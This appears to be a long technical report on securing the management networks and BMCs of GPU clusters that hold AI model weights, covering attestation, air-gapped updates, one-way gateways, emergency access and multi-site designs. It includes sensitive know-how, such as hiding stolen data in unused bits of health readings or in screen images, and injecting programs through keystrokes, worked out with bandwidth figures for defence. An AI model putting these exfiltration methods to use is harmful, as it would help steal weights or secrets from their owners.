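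According to Industrial Cyber, the NSA and CISA warn that TPM attestation and security software on the host are ineffective against a compromised BMC. A TPM normally reports on the host's start-up, which an intruder on the BMC may leave unchanged. Having a TPM also doesn't guarantee that anyone collects measurements of the BMC. The agencies advise owners to place sensitive work on hardware that audits both host and BMC firmware.

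They also suggest regularly capturing the BMC's firmware and inspecting it for changes. After iLOBleed, it would be unwise to trust a copy that the BMC itself supplies. A signed measurement from a separate chip is better evidence, and a management server can collect these measurements from thousands of machines without a technician.

A check made at start-up can miss malicious code that runs only in the BMC's working memory. Restarting the BMC removes this code and normally leaves the host running. Regular restarts are therefore a precaution that causes little disruption, but they don't fix the flaw that let the attacker in.

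### Designs that distrust or replace the BMC

Some companies have redesigned the management hardware to give it less power. AWS, for example, uses its own Nitro cards and security chip. The Nitro controller starts first and checks the motherboard's firmware before it lets the main processors run. The security chip prevents software on the host from changing that firmware, which blocks much of the path from host to controller. AWS says its staff cannot log in to these hosts and can use only a restricted set of recorded commands.

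Oxide, a US company that sells complete racks, replaced the BMC with a simple microcontroller and a separate root-of-trust chip. The microcontroller runs Hubris, a small open-source operating system that Oxide wrote, and handles power, cooling and a serial console. It has no graphical console or virtual USB drive, so an attacker has fewer functions to abuse. Oxide designed these racks for general computing, and a training cluster's owner can't easily transfer the controller to NVIDIA's hardware.

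Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, runs AI requests from the company's phones and computers. Its production servers have no remote shell or interactive debugging tools, and can export only predefined logs and measurements. A user's device encrypts its request only to servers that attest to running software listed in a public log. These restrictions are meant to prevent even Apple's administrators from reading the requests.

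A training cluster could adopt parts of this approach with conventional hardware. Staff could disable the remote console and virtual media on production servers, leaving power control, sensors and signed updates available. If a server failed, they would remove it from the cluster, erase its keys and only then enable the console to repair it. Engineers could not examine a fault while it was happening, but that seems acceptable for servers that hold valuable weights.

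All of these designs still depend on the maker's code and signing keys. They also have to let someone turn machines off, so none of them prevents a shutdown by a person with the right access.

### Separating customers in a shared GPU cloud

A cloud that rents out whole GPU servers is hard to protect with these controls, because a dishonest customer already has administrator rights on a host. Moore reports that providers disable KCS for this reason. Blocking the drivers would not stop such a customer, who chooses the operating system.

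A provider can test its segmentation by renting one of its own servers and trying to reach:

- the server's BMC, through the host interface and the network link inside the chassis;
- any BMC or management server, from the production network;
- another customer's BMC, from the rented server's BMC, which the testers may enter with a valid login.

All of these attempts should fail. The last one matters because it assumes the barrier between host and BMC has already failed, as it has on several products. The owner of a private cluster should run the same test, since an intruder who compromised a single host would be in the same position as the dishonest customer.

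BTW Media notes that customers may receive delegated access to the console. Offering the console through the provider's own web service would be safer than handing out BMC accounts, because the customer would need neither a BMC password nor a route to the management network. When a customer leaves, the provider should verify the BMC's firmware, settings and accounts before the next customer arrives.

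Rack-scale systems make it harder to separate customers. Two customers with different compute trays in one GB200 rack would share its power shelves and NVLink switch trays. An intruder who reached a power shelf's controller could affect both customers, even if the provider had carefully isolated their BMCs. Renting out whole racks avoids most of this problem, and large training customers will usually want whole racks anyway.

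Customers who rent virtual machines don't control the host, so they have to break out of the virtual machine to reach KCS. But the provider controls the host and its BMC in either case. An AI company that puts its weights on rented servers therefore trusts the provider's staff, management servers and network as much as its own. Confidential computing on both the processor and the GPU reduces how much the company has to trust the provider, if the company checks the attestation itself before it releases the keys to its weights.

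## Bringing updates in and taking health data out of an isolated cluster

An isolated cluster still needs firmware, licences and security data from outside, and its owner sometimes needs a manufacturer's help with a fault. According to NVIDIA's *Pre-Deployment Checklist*, most sites that install Mission Control, the company's cluster software, are air-gapped, with no outbound internet access. Staff download the software, firmware and licences on a connected computer before they travel to the site.

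But NVIDIA uses "air-gapped" loosely. Its checklist also includes testing remote access before staff travel, through a VPN, a jump host (another name for a bastion) or a crash cart (a screen and keyboard on a trolley). A site with only a crash cart may have no outside connection, while a site with a VPN has a filtered two-way connection, the weakest of the three degrees of isolation. NVIDIA's experience is therefore good evidence that large clusters can run without the internet, but weaker evidence that they can run with no outside connection.

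### Local replacements for outside services

The largest imports are software and firmware. NVIDIA's *Installing on “Air-Gapped” Systems* explains that most software updates for its DGX servers normally come over the network from NVIDIA. An isolated site instead needs a mirror, a local copy of the supplier's files that machines inside can download from.

Mission Control has a tool for filling a mirror. NVIDIA's *Downloading NMC Artifacts with nmc-airgap and Helper Scripts* describes how staff give the tool a list of files, which it downloads into a bundle on a connected computer. Staff then carry the bundle in and load it into a private registry, a local store of software packages that the owner has to provide. The files for automated hardware repair alone total about 130 gigabytes, and NVIDIA warns that downloading and loading them can each take over an hour. Staff get firmware for the control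 servers separately, from the servers' makers. Once the files are inside, Mission Control can install firmware on a rack's compute trays and switches, so no BMC has to contact a manufacturer.

After the transfer, NVIDIA's tool computes a hash of each file and compares it with a list in the bundle. This catches accidental damage but protects poorly against tampering, because someone who can change a file in the bundle can also change the list. The maker's digital signature protects better, because an attacker can't forge it without the maker's signing key. If a file has no signature, staff can get its hash from the maker by a separate route.

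The owner can issue certificates for the management servers and BMCs inside the cluster. Microsoft includes this in the setup of its disconnected product, and NVIDIA's hardware-repair software has a setup wizard for managing self-signed certificates.

Certificates from manufacturers are harder to manage, because a manufacturer may revoke one after somebody steals its key. A connected machine can check with the issuer whether a certificate is still valid, but an isolated one needs a revocation list, a signed file that staff can import. Each list gives the date by which the next is due. If the next list is late, strict software may reject every certificate the list covers, including valid ones, while lenient software may accept a revoked one. Stopping a training run over a late delivery would be excessive, so it makes sense to raise an alarm first and reject certificates only after a longer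 delay. With weekly imports, the cluster could trust a stolen key for up to a week after the manufacturer revokes its certificate.

The reference values for attestation change with each firmware release, so staff should import the new values in the same package as the firmware. Otherwise, correctly updated GPUs will fail the check. The verifier has to accept both the old and new values during a rollout, but staff should remove the old ones afterwards. If they don't, a machine that an attacker has returned to older, flawed firmware will still pass.

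Most licences only require bringing a file into the cluster. NVIDIA's virtual GPU software, for example, can use a licence file locked to one machine instead of borrowing a licence from a server. NVIDIA ties the licence for its InfiniBand management software to the appliance's hardware address, so a replacement appliance would presumably need a new licence. Some products also require data to leave the cluster. F5's *Manage licensing in disconnected (air-gapped) environments* describes a monitoring product whose users carry a usage report out and bring a licence file back. An owner should ask about this requirement before buying, because it means regular exports from a site that might otherwise need very few.

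Clocks need an outside reference because they drift; a quartz clock with an error of 20 parts per million drifts by 1.7 seconds a day, or about ten and a half minutes a year. Connected machines usually correct their clocks by exchanging messages with a time server on the internet. An isolated site can instead get the time from a GPS receiver on the roof, which sends nothing out, and distribute it from a server inside. GPS signals are weak and a nearby transmitter can imitate them, so the server should also have a good local clock and reject sudden jumps. Otherwise, an attacker who set the time back could make an old revocation list look current.

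Fault diagnosis is the hardest service to replace, because the people who know the hardware best work for its manufacturer. Staff can do more of it themselves with the right tools. They have to download NVIDIA's diagnostic programs for hardware repair separately, in some cases obtain a licence, and put the programs on the head node in advance. If the programs are missing during an outage, the owner will have to wait for another transfer.

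When staff need outside help, they should send as little data as possible. An error code and a part number may be enough for the manufacturer to send a replacement. A crash dump, which is a copy of a machine's memory from when it failed, may contain model weights or encryption keys. Letting the manufacturer's engineer examine the dump on the owner's premises would be safer than sending it out.

### What disconnected products lose

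Azure Local is a version of Microsoft's Azure cloud software that runs in customers' own buildings. Microsoft's *Acquire disconnected operations for Azure Local* describes two options for running it disconnected, one with limited connectivity and one air-gapped. In both, the software that controls the servers runs on site. The limited connection makes support and updates simpler. Air-gapped customers have to carry updates in and support logs out themselves, starting with a download of more than 250 gigabytes. They also need extra hardware for the control software, which Microsoft specified during the preview period as at least three servers with 96 gigabytes of memory each.

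Those losses seem tolerable, but Computer Weekly's *Azure Local Disconnected looks the part for sovereignty. It isn’t*, a critical opinion piece on the February 2026 release, describes more serious ones. Microsoft's service for running containerized applications did not work in fully air-gapped installations. The disconnected product was limited to about one rack, and a larger version needed a permanent connection to Microsoft's network. Microsoft has published newer versions since, so some of this may be out of date. Azure Local isn't a system for training large models, but its limits are a good reason to test a disconnected product at full size before buying it.

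Google designed its air-gapped cloud for sites with no connection to Google. According to Computer Weekly, it has won contracts with NATO, the British defence ministry and the German armed forces. Google tells customers to bring the software in on a portable drive, check its hash and download the documentation for offline use. It also warns that its support interface might not be available.

BMC firmware needs a separate update on a smaller Google appliance for disconnected sites. Google's *Update and patch device* tells users to update the firmware of the motherboard and the iLO, HPE's BMC, after the main upgrade. Staff who stopped after the main upgrade would be running current software with old BMC firmware.

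Isolating a cluster mostly makes NVIDIA's tools less convenient to use. NVIDIA's *Known limitations (NMC 2.3)* explains that the download tool can't load packages into the private registry, so staff need other programs to do it. The tool also misses some of the packages that a component depends on, and staff have to list those by hand. A missing package takes a few minutes to fix on a connected cluster, but on an isolated one it may require another trip through the whole import process.

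### One-way gateways

Staff who import files every week may prefer a one-way gateway to carrying drives. The sending computer transmits each file as numbered packets, and the receiving computer reassembles the file and checks it. The receiver can't send back a request for a missing packet, so the sender repeats the data or adds extra data that the receiver can use to fill small gaps. At one gigabit per second, the 130-gigabyte repair bundle would take about 17 minutes to cross, or 35 minutes if sent twice.

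Redfish can't work directly through such a gateway. Its requests travel over TCP, so the management software must send an opening packet and receive the BMC's answer before it can send a request. That answer can't return through the gateway. Setting up encryption and signing in would also require replies. A firmware update would too, because the operator has to monitor its progress before restarting the device, as NVIDIA describes for its BlueField cards.

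IPMI uses UDP, which has no opening exchange, so the first message of a login could reach the BMC. The login would still fail because the client needs numbers from the BMC's replies. But the predictable session numbers and unprotected commands that Moore found weaken this barrier. If a gateway passed raw packets straight to the management network, an outsider might be able to send a command to a flawed BMC without seeing any reply. An inward gateway should therefore deliver files to one computer inside and never forward packets to a BMC.

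The direction of a one-way gateway determines which attacks it can stop. One that only lets data in keeps the model weights from leaving, but it can still deliver doctored firmware. That firmware could be set to act on a certain date, so the attacker wouldn't have to send a signal to trigger it.

An outward gateway blocks incoming commands and firmware, but an attacker could still use it to send secrets out. The attacker would first need to get a program into the cluster that can write to the gateway, perhaps through an insider or an update that staff carried in by hand. For monitoring, the BMCs send their alerts to a collector inside the cluster, which replies to the BMCs normally and passes a copy of each alert to the gateway.

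An owner who installs a one-way gateway in each direction has a two-way connection again. An attacker could send a program in through the inward gateway, receive its output through the outward one, and then send further instructions. Each gateway still blocks traffic in the wrong direction, but the owner now also depends on checking incoming files and limiting outgoing data. If the main concern is theft of the weights, it would be better to bring updates in through a gateway and carry fault reports out by hand, because the updates are large and the reports are small.

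### How much health data could leak

The amount of data that an outward gateway normally carries determines how useful it would be to a thief. Suppose that each of 10,000 servers sends 500 readings of 8 bytes every 10 seconds:

- 10,000 × 500 × 8 bytes = 40 megabytes every 10 seconds, or 4 megabytes per second
- 1 terabyte ÷ 4 megabytes per second = 250,000 seconds, or about 2.9 days

If a thief replaced every reading with stolen data, the graphs would look absurd and the staff outside would notice. The thief could instead hide data in the unused bits of each reading. A temperature between 0 and 120 degrees, to the nearest tenth, needs only 11 of the 64 bits in an 8-byte reading. By using 40 of the others, the thief could take out a terabyte in 4.6 days while the graphs still looked normal.

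The owner can shrink the channel by sending fewer, shorter and less frequent readings. In this table, the last two rows replace the individual servers' readings with summaries for each rack of 18 servers or for the whole cluster:

| Data sent out | Rate | Time for one terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 500 readings of 8 bytes per server, every 10 seconds | 4 MB/s | 2.9 days |
| 20 readings of 2 bytes per server, every minute | 6.7 kB/s | 4.8 years |
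| 20 readings of 2 bytes per rack, every minute | 371 bytes/s | 85 years |
| 20 readings of 2 bytes for the cluster, every minute | 0.67 bytes/s | 47,500 years |

These times depend on the size of the stolen file. A thief could shrink the two-terabyte model described earlier to half a terabyte by storing each weight in four bits, with some loss of quality. The transfer in the second row would then take 2.4 years, which is too short if the model will still be valuable by then.

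Rack summaries seem a good compromise. Staff outside would see the hottest temperature and the number of failed GPUs in each rack, while staff inside would keep the full readings for diagnosis. An exporter, a separate computer just inside the boundary, should produce the summaries. It should round every number, reject impossible values and send fixed-length messages at fixed times. It should not pass on free text such as log entries, because a thief can hide far more data in text than in a two-digit temperature.

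This works even if an attacker controls every server, because the attacker can send no more than fits in the summary. An attacker who takes over the exporter can bypass that limit, so the connection itself should also be slow. A serial line at 9,600 bits per second carries 960 bytes per second, which is enough for the rack summaries. A terabyte would take 33 years to cross it, whatever software the attacker had installed. Connecting only the outgoing data wire would also make the line a one-way gateway.

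IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* lists management networks among the routes by which weights could leave a data centre, and notes that weights are harder to steal covertly than ideas because of their size. A slow outbound connection protects small secrets much less. A 32-byte encryption key would fit into one minute of the smallest feed in the table, and would be useful to someone who already had an encrypted copy of the weights.

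### An urgent BMC patch

Suppose a cluster has 10,000 servers and no outside connection, and the server maker releases a fix for a BMC flaw. Like the 2025 AMI flaw, it lets anyone on the management network take over a BMC without a password.

Staff download the fix on a connected computer and check the maker's signature with a public key obtained earlier. They also check that the release covers the right CVE number and server model. They then run a virus scan, but most scanners look for malware that runs on ordinary computers and may miss altered BMC firmware. Unpacking the file and comparing it with the previous version is slower but more informative, because a small security fix shouldn't change dozens of unrelated programs.

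Operators then install the new firmware on a spare server of the same model outside the cluster. They check that the flaw is gone, test the power control and console, and watch for network connections that the old firmware didn't make. This test may miss malicious code that waits for a certain date, so it can't replace the signature check.

One person writes the file to a new drive and another approves it. Staff check the signature again on a dedicated computer inside the boundary. The drive then stays inside or goes into a shredder, because it could carry an entire model out of the building. Staff then try the update on a small group of servers and roll it out in batches, as usual.

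With illustrative times for each step, and the ten-hour rollout calculated earlier, the comparison with a connected cluster looks like this:

| Step | Isolated cluster | Connected cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Download and signature check | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Scan and comparison with the old version | 4 hours | |
| Test on a spare server outside | 24 hours | |
| Transfer and second signature check | 4 hours | |
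| Trial group in the cluster | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Rollout to 10,000 servers | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| Total | 68 hours | 36 hours |

Isolation leaves the flaw open for 68 hours instead of 36. For small risks, the chance that someone exploits the flaw is roughly the hourly chance multiplied by the number of hours. The isolated cluster is therefore safer if isolation reduces the hourly chance by more than 47% (1 − 36/68).

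That threshold is much lower if we include the wait for the server maker's update. Lenovo's update for the AMI flaw arrived 37 days after AMI's fix became public, and both clusters would have had to wait for it. Their exposures would then be 924 and 956 hours, so isolation would need to reduce the hourly chance by only about 3%. Nobody can measure these chances well, but keeping every outsider off the management network should easily reduce them by that much. Isolation would not reduce the risk from an insider who already has access to that network.

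The result depends on having a fast route for urgent files. If staff imported updates only once a month, a fix would wait 15 days on average, and the reduction needed would rise to about 30%. News of the flaw can enter much faster than the patch, so staff inside could restrict access to the affected BMCs on the day they read the advisory, as the owner of a connected cluster would.

The delay may even help with routine updates. An owner who waits a few weeks can learn from other customers whether a release breaks servers, and the maker has time to withdraw a bad one.

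### What security standards require of management networks

RAND, a US research organisation, created the best-known scale for protecting model weights. Its 2024 report, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, defines five security levels and covers 38 ways an attacker could steal weights. The levels describe which attackers a site can withstand, from opportunistic criminals to the most capable states, so choosing one doesn't settle how an owner should connect its BMCs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* states that current best practice at AI companies falls short of the highest level, SL5.

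A draft standard for that level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), appeared in March 2026. It divides its controls into families such as access control, configuration, supply chains and communications. No family is specific to management networks, so an owner would have to gather the rules that apply to a BMC from several families. The draft also lists network security as a subject with open questions.

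NIST, the US standards agency, has published guidance for high-performance computing systems, the supercomputers that scientists use. The guidance divides a system into zones for computing, storage, access and management. Administrators configure and monitor the machines from the management zone, while connections to outside networks belong in the access zone. A companion document adapts NIST's general catalogue of security controls to these systems.

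In July 2026, NIST published a draft that extends this approach to AI. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) keeps the four zones and gives the management zone more responsibility for logging and detecting unusual activity. It includes BMCs among the threats to an AI data centre, but its description of the management zone covers the servers and software that administrators use and doesn't mention the separate network that connects the BMCs. An owner could follow that description and still run BMC traffic through the same switches as storage traffic.

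Guo and Tomlinson also note that high-security data centres can limit the speed of their incoming and outgoing gateways, which supports the case for a slow health feed. They don't specify there what the limit should be or whether a gateway should be one-way. Their draft leaves supply chains, staff and the building's power and cooling controls to a separate project, although doctored firmware is a supply-chain problem and an isolated site depends on the staff who carry its drives.

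More guidance is coming. For a July 2026 workshop, NIST scheduled talks on the SL5 controls, a RAND standard for SL3 and a wider framework for AI data centres. Meanwhile, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends starting from NIST's controls for high-impact systems and documenting where management networks need additional ones. For an isolated cluster, those additions would include the direction in which each gateway may pass data, the format and maximum rate of the health feed, and a ban on removing drives once they enter the building.

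## Remote staff, emergency access and clusters spread over several sites

Updates and fault reports can wait for the next transfer, but a failed network switch needs immediate attention, even at night when the engineer who knows how to repair it may be at home. Data centres usually have a second way to reach their equipment when the main network is down. An isolated cluster needs one too, but the usual kind connects to the outside, which would break the cluster's isolation.

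### Why operators want a second way in

Operators can reach a BMC only while the management network works. Where management traffic shares switches with other traffic, as in NVIDIA's GB200 design, a configuration mistake on those switches could stop a training job and lock out the people who would repair it.

A console server, a small computer with many serial ports, avoids this problem. Each port is wired to the text console of a switch, router or server. An engineer who signs in to the console server can repair a switch with broken network settings, because the serial line doesn't depend on them. The console server has its own connection, often a cellular modem or a line from a second carrier. A second carrier helps only if its cable takes a different path, because digging can cut both cables if they share a trench.

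Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a report for Canada's telecoms regulator, describes an outage at a company without an independent management link. On 8 July 2022, the core of Rogers' network crashed and more than 12 million customers lost service. The management network ran over the same core, so remote staff couldn't reach the failed routers, and the control centre had no backup line from another carrier. Staff had to travel to the equipment. They took about 14 hours to find the cause of the outage, which lasted 26 hours. They also had trouble contacting each other because they relied on Rogers' own mobile and internet services. The company had to send them SIM cards from its competitors.

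Rogers then built a separate management network and bought backup lines from other carriers. In July 2026, Rogers said it had carried out all the recommended measures by July 2025, in a statement included in the regulator's file on the outage, CRTC's *General Information*.

### Meta's outage of October 2021

Meta, then named Facebook, had out-of-band access, but it failed along with the main network on 4 October 2021. During routine maintenance on the backbone, the network that joins the company's data centres, a command meant to measure capacity took down all of the backbone's connections (Facebook, 2021). An audit tool should have blocked the command, but a bug in the tool let it through.

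The company's DNS servers, which translate web names into network addresses, automatically stop announcing themselves to the internet if they can't reach the data centres. The backbone failure made them all do so at once. Without DNS, many of the internal tools engineers would have used to find the fault stopped working too.

Facebook sent engineers to the data centres because both the main and out-of-band networks were unavailable. The buildings were hard to enter, and the routers were hard to modify even with physical access. The outage lasted about six hours, according to Richard (2022) in *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*.

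Facebook's account doesn't explain why the out-of-band access failed. In a mailing-list post, *FB Outage AAR I*, Metz (2021) guessed that engineers didn't have the IP addresses of the out-of-band equipment and expected DNS to supply them. Meta has not confirmed this, but such mistakes are common. An emergency link can have its own cable and still depend on the main network for name lookups, password checks or a second authentication factor. Operators can find these dependencies by disconnecting the main network during planned maintenance and trying to sign in over the emergency link. Staff should also keep a printed list of IP addresses and a few emergency accounts that work without a central login server.

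Restoring the connections was risky because power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return to full load could have damaged electrical systems. The engineers brought services back gradually, as they had practised in drills. A GPU cluster would also need a gradual restart after a mass shutdown.

Facebook judged that its strong physical security was worth a slower recovery from a rare accident. An AI company has even more reason to accept this tradeoff for training, because no customers are waiting for the result. If a GPU-hour costs two dollars, for illustration, six idle hours on 100,000 GPUs cost $1.2 million, which is substantial but small compared with the loss of a leading model's weights.

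### How an emergency link can end the isolation

Outsiders can find thousands of emergency access devices on the public internet. Moore's 2026 scan identified 6,345 console servers, 707 IP KVMs (devices that carry a computer's keyboard, video and mouse signals over a network) and 875 power distribution units, excluding decoys. The count doesn't show how many of these devices an attacker could get into, or which of them lead to anything valuable.

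Once an attacker finds such a device, it may be easy to break into. The security company Forescout studied serial-to-IP converters, which are similar to console servers but mostly connect industrial equipment. It automatically analyzed firmware from five makers and found an average of 2,255 known Linux kernel flaws per image, though many are probably in code that the converters never use. The researchers also examined products from two makers, Lantronix and Silex, by hand. They found 22 new flaws, some of which give an attacker full control, and these are stronger evidence that the devices are vulnerable. One of the affected Lantronix models is a rack-mounted unit with up to 32 ports, much like a console server. According to The Hacker News (2026), Forescout counted nearly 20,000 converters online.

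In a 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, attackers exploited the weakness of these devices by corrupting the firmware of several converters so that operators couldn't control substations remotely. An attacker who wanted to stop a training cluster could do the same to its console servers just before switching off the hosts, and staff would then have to repair both by hand.

A cellular modem is especially dangerous to an isolated cluster because its traffic never passes through the boundary firewall. If the owner has limited the official exit to one megabit per second, sending out a terabyte through it would take 93 days. A modem that can upload at 50 megabits per second would send the same amount in 44 hours. A carrier can keep the modem off the public internet by placing it on a private network, but the owner then depends on the carrier's settings and staff.

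Limiting the emergency link to the speed of a serial line would make theft through it impractical. But an intruder could still use a router's console to change its settings and open a faster route. The link should therefore reach only the equipment that staff need in an emergency, and preferably not the routers at the boundary.

These points don't rule out console servers. They can run on separate cables to a control room in the same building, giving staff a second path to broken equipment without any outside connection. An alarm in the control room that can send a few fixed codes to a phone is enough to summon an expert at night. The expert must then come in unless the owner provides some form of remote access.

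### Four arrangements for operators

| Arrangement | Route that remains | Staff and delay | What a thief could do with a stolen operator account |
|---|---|---|---|
| All operators on site | No network route | About ten people per site for two posts; minutes for common faults, perhaps a day for a visiting expert | Nothing from outside the building |
| Control room on a private line | A two-way line to one other guarded building | About ten people for all sites, plus technicians at each; minutes | Everything the account allows, but only from a computer on that line |
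| Brokered session | Screen images out, keystrokes and mouse movements in | Experts on call at home; minutes | Everything the account allows, from anywhere, if the thief also passes the second identity check |
| Access switched on physically for a limited time | An ordinary remote connection, but only while it is on | Someone on site at all hours to operate the switch; perhaps half an hour | Nothing while it is off, and everything the account allows while it is on |

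Staffing one post day and night takes five people, because a year has 8,760 hours and a full-time employee works about 1,800 of them. Two posts, or ten people, let a second person approve dangerous commands at any hour. Ten salaries are a small cost for a large GPU cluster, but it may be harder to persuade specialists in rare faults to live nearby and work at night.

Even if all operators work on site, a dishonest employee could create a remote route by attaching an IP KVM with a cellular modem to a control workstation, which would treat it as an ordinary screen and keyboard. An accomplice abroad could then use the workstation as if in the room. runZero's *Out-of-Band, Part 1* reports that North Korean attackers have used IP KVMs to fake their presence in a country. The owner can lock workstations inside cabinets so that nobody can reach the ports. This is more reliable than a list of approved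 keyboards, because a device might imitate one of them.

A control room on a private line needs the same guards and entry checks as the cluster, because a person there has the same powers. The most likely mistake is to connect its workstations to the office network so that operators can read email. An intruder on the office network could then reach the cluster through those workstations. Operators should have a separate computer for email.

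A brokered session lets operators work from home without giving their computers a route into the cluster. A server at the boundary, the broker, opens the session inside the cluster and sends the operator only a picture of the screen. It accepts keystrokes and mouse movements but blocks the clipboard, file transfers and printing. This stops malware on the operator's computer from connecting to a BMC directly, but the malware can still send keystrokes through the session. If the broker accepts 20 characters a second, malware could enter a 100-kilobyte program, encoded as about 133 kilobytes of text, in just under two hours.

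The picture can also carry data out. Suppose a program inside the cluster divides a screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels into black and white squares, each four pixels wide:

- 1,920 × 1,080 ÷ 16 = 129,600 squares, or 16,200 bytes per picture
- at 10 pictures a second, 162 kilobytes a second
- 1 terabyte ÷ 162 kilobytes per second = 6.2 million seconds, or 71 days

Anyone who watched the recording would notice a screen full of flickering squares. But a denser pattern could carry data faster, so the broker's outgoing line should also have a fixed speed limit. The broker is the weakest point because an intruder who takes it over gets an ordinary two-way connection. This arrangement therefore counts only as a filtered connection.

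With physically switched access, someone on site turns a key that connects the remote line, and a timer disconnects it. A guard can do this without knowing anything about the cluster. The switch has to disconnect the cable or cut its power, because an intruder could turn a software setting back on. A time limit alone gives poor protection, because an intruder could copy out 900 gigabytes in a two-hour session at one gigabit per second. Limiting the line to 10 megabits per second reduces that to 9 gigabytes, so copying out a two-terabyte model would take about 222 sessions.

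An attacker already inside the cluster could cause a fault to get staff to turn the key. The guard should confirm each request by calling a known number, and staff should treat a run of unexplained faults as a possible attack. Even so, a line that is on for ten hours a month gives a thief far fewer opportunities than one that is always on.

The management software also affects how much damage a stolen account can do. NVIDIA Infra Controller, which manages GPU hosts and their DPUs, has a page where administrators can switch hosts off, reset their BMCs and change their boot order. NVIDIA describes a peer-review step for changes sent to a BMC from this page, but doesn't mention one for power commands. Automatic firmware updates are better protected against a mass failure, because the software selects only healthy machines that no customer is using and won't start more updates if that would leave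 too few machines in service. An owner who allows remote operators could apply a similar limit to power commands and require someone on site to approve any command that exceeds it.

### Access for the manufacturer's repair engineers

Some faults need an engineer from the manufacturer, who may expect to connect from another country. Repairing a single failed server is rarely urgent, because staff can replace it with a spare and let the repair wait until the engineer can travel.

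Repairs are safest outside the cluster. Staff remove the server, take out its drives, erase its keys and connect it to a separate repair bench. The engineer can then use the remote console and diagnostic programs without reaching any other machine. The bench can have an internet connection for remote engineers if it never connects to the cluster and nobody moves equipment from it straight back to the cluster. A repaired server needs the same firmware check as a new one before it returns, because the engineer could have changed anything on it.

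Some equipment, such as a core switch or a power shelf, may have to stay in place, and its failure may stop the whole training run. An escorted visit is then better than a remote session, and the engineer should use the owner's computer. If a visit would take too long, the engineer can give instructions by telephone while the owner's staff type. This is slow and prone to mistakes, but the engineer needs no account and can't send a command that the staff haven't seen. A brokered session limited to the faulty device is a reasonable last resort, on an account that staff create for that repair and delete afterwards.

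Secrets can also leave the building in replaced parts, since a failed motherboard still holds its BMC's passwords. The owner should change those passwords before returning the board, or pay for the part and destroy it. Destroying it seems better when the board is too damaged for staff to check what it contains.

### One management plane or several

A company may spread one training job over several sites because no single site has enough electricity. The training traffic needs fast links between the sites, and operators may be tempted to manage all the sites through those same links.

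NVIDIA's *Glossary* describes how Infra Controller manages several sites. Each site has its own control software, which discovers machines, sends commands to their BMCs and stores their records. A central layer runs operations that involve more than one site. An agent at each site requests tasks from the central layer, passes them to the local control software and sends inventory data back. The glossary doesn't cover training jobs that span sites.

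This is a sensible compromise. Each site has a separate task queue, and the local software should be able to keep managing its machines if the link to the centre fails. But the replies to the agent's requests carry commands, as with the manufacturers' cloud consoles. The central layer's "provider admin" role covers sites, hardware and racks across an organisation, and the release notes for NVIDIA's version 0.8 list power control and firmware updates for whole racks. Someone who stole such an account could probably switch off machines at every site.

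An accident could spread the same way. At Meta, one command disconnected every data centre because the single audit tool meant to catch such mistakes did not stop it. Communications of the ACM quotes Johnny Young, a former IBM security specialist, who found it alarming that the tool could be a single point of failure.

The alternative is a complete and independent management plane at each site. Staff then have to maintain several sets of accounts, servers and software, and may let them drift apart. With two operators always on duty at each of five sites, the company would need 50 operators instead of ten. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what really has to cross between the sites. The following figures assume 5,000 servers at each site:

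| Information | Why other sites need it | Illustrative amount from each site | Does it need a live two-way link? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job state | All sites must pause and restart from the same point | 1 kB per second, or 86 MB a day | Yes |
| Inventory | Planning capacity and sharing spare parts | 2 kB per server, or 10 MB a day | No |
| Firmware versions | Mixed versions can cause faults that are hard to trace | 200 bytes per server, or 1 MB a day | No |
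| Alarms | A fault at one site may soon appear at the others | 1,000 alarms of 200 bytes, or 0.2 MB a day | No, but they should arrive quickly |

Only the job state needs an immediate reply, and the training software can send it over the production network with the rest of the job's traffic. The other items are reports, and none of them requires a computer at one site to command a BMC at another. The company can therefore run a separate management plane at each site and collect the reports in one place, where experts can see every site but have to ask local staff to act. That seems the better arrangement for valuable weights, even though it needs 40 more operators.

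### Whether encrypted links keep the sites isolated

Several sites can count as one isolated cluster if the links between them admit nothing from outside. Each link then needs an encryptor at each end that encrypts everything it sends and discards anything the other didn't encrypt. The carrier, or anyone else with access to the fibre, could still cut the link, delay its traffic or measure how much there was, but couldn't read the data or insert commands.

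That protection depends on the encryptors, which are computers with firmware, flaws and management ports. One side of each connects to the outside network. If the link runs over the public internet, anyone can send packets to that side, whereas on a dedicated fibre an attacker first has to reach the cable or the carrier's equipment. An encrypted link is less secure than having no outside connection, because a serious flaw in an encryptor could open both sites to an attacker. Using two encryptors in series, from different makers, would help, since an intruder in the outer one would see only data that the inner one had already encrypted. Staff should manage both encryptors from inside the boundary, never through the outer network.

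Links that carry training traffic between sites have to be fast, which also makes them fast enough to carry a stolen copy of the model. A speed limit therefore can't protect them as it protects a health feed. Management reports should have their own slow channel, with separate keys and a filter at each end that accepts only the expected messages. Otherwise, an intruder at one site could use the training link to reach every BMC at the others.

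Suppose the 100,000-GPU cluster counted earlier is spread equally over five sites. Each site needs 278 GB200 racks, which have 24,742 management addresses in total. If each site has a separate management plane and the filters work, an intruder in one plane can directly attack a fifth of the machines. If the sites share a plane, the intruder may reach all of them.

Separating the sites gives less protection against theft. A common way to spread a training job is to give each site a complete copy of the model and different data to train it on, so an attacker could steal the model by breaking into only the least protected site. One site's failure could also stop the whole job, unless the training software can continue without it. All the sites therefore need the same standard of protection, including any small site added later for extra power.

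Doctored or faulty firmware can reach every site without crossing a network link between them, because staff bring the same file to each. Updating one site a week before the others would limit the damage, although an urgent security fix might not allow the wait. Success at the first site doesn't justify relaxing the checks on a different change. Rogers first rated its network upgrade high risk, but its risk-assessment system had reduced the rating to low by the sixth phase because the earlier phases had gone well. According to Xona Partners, staff therefore didn't have to test the next change in a laboratory, and that change caused the outage.
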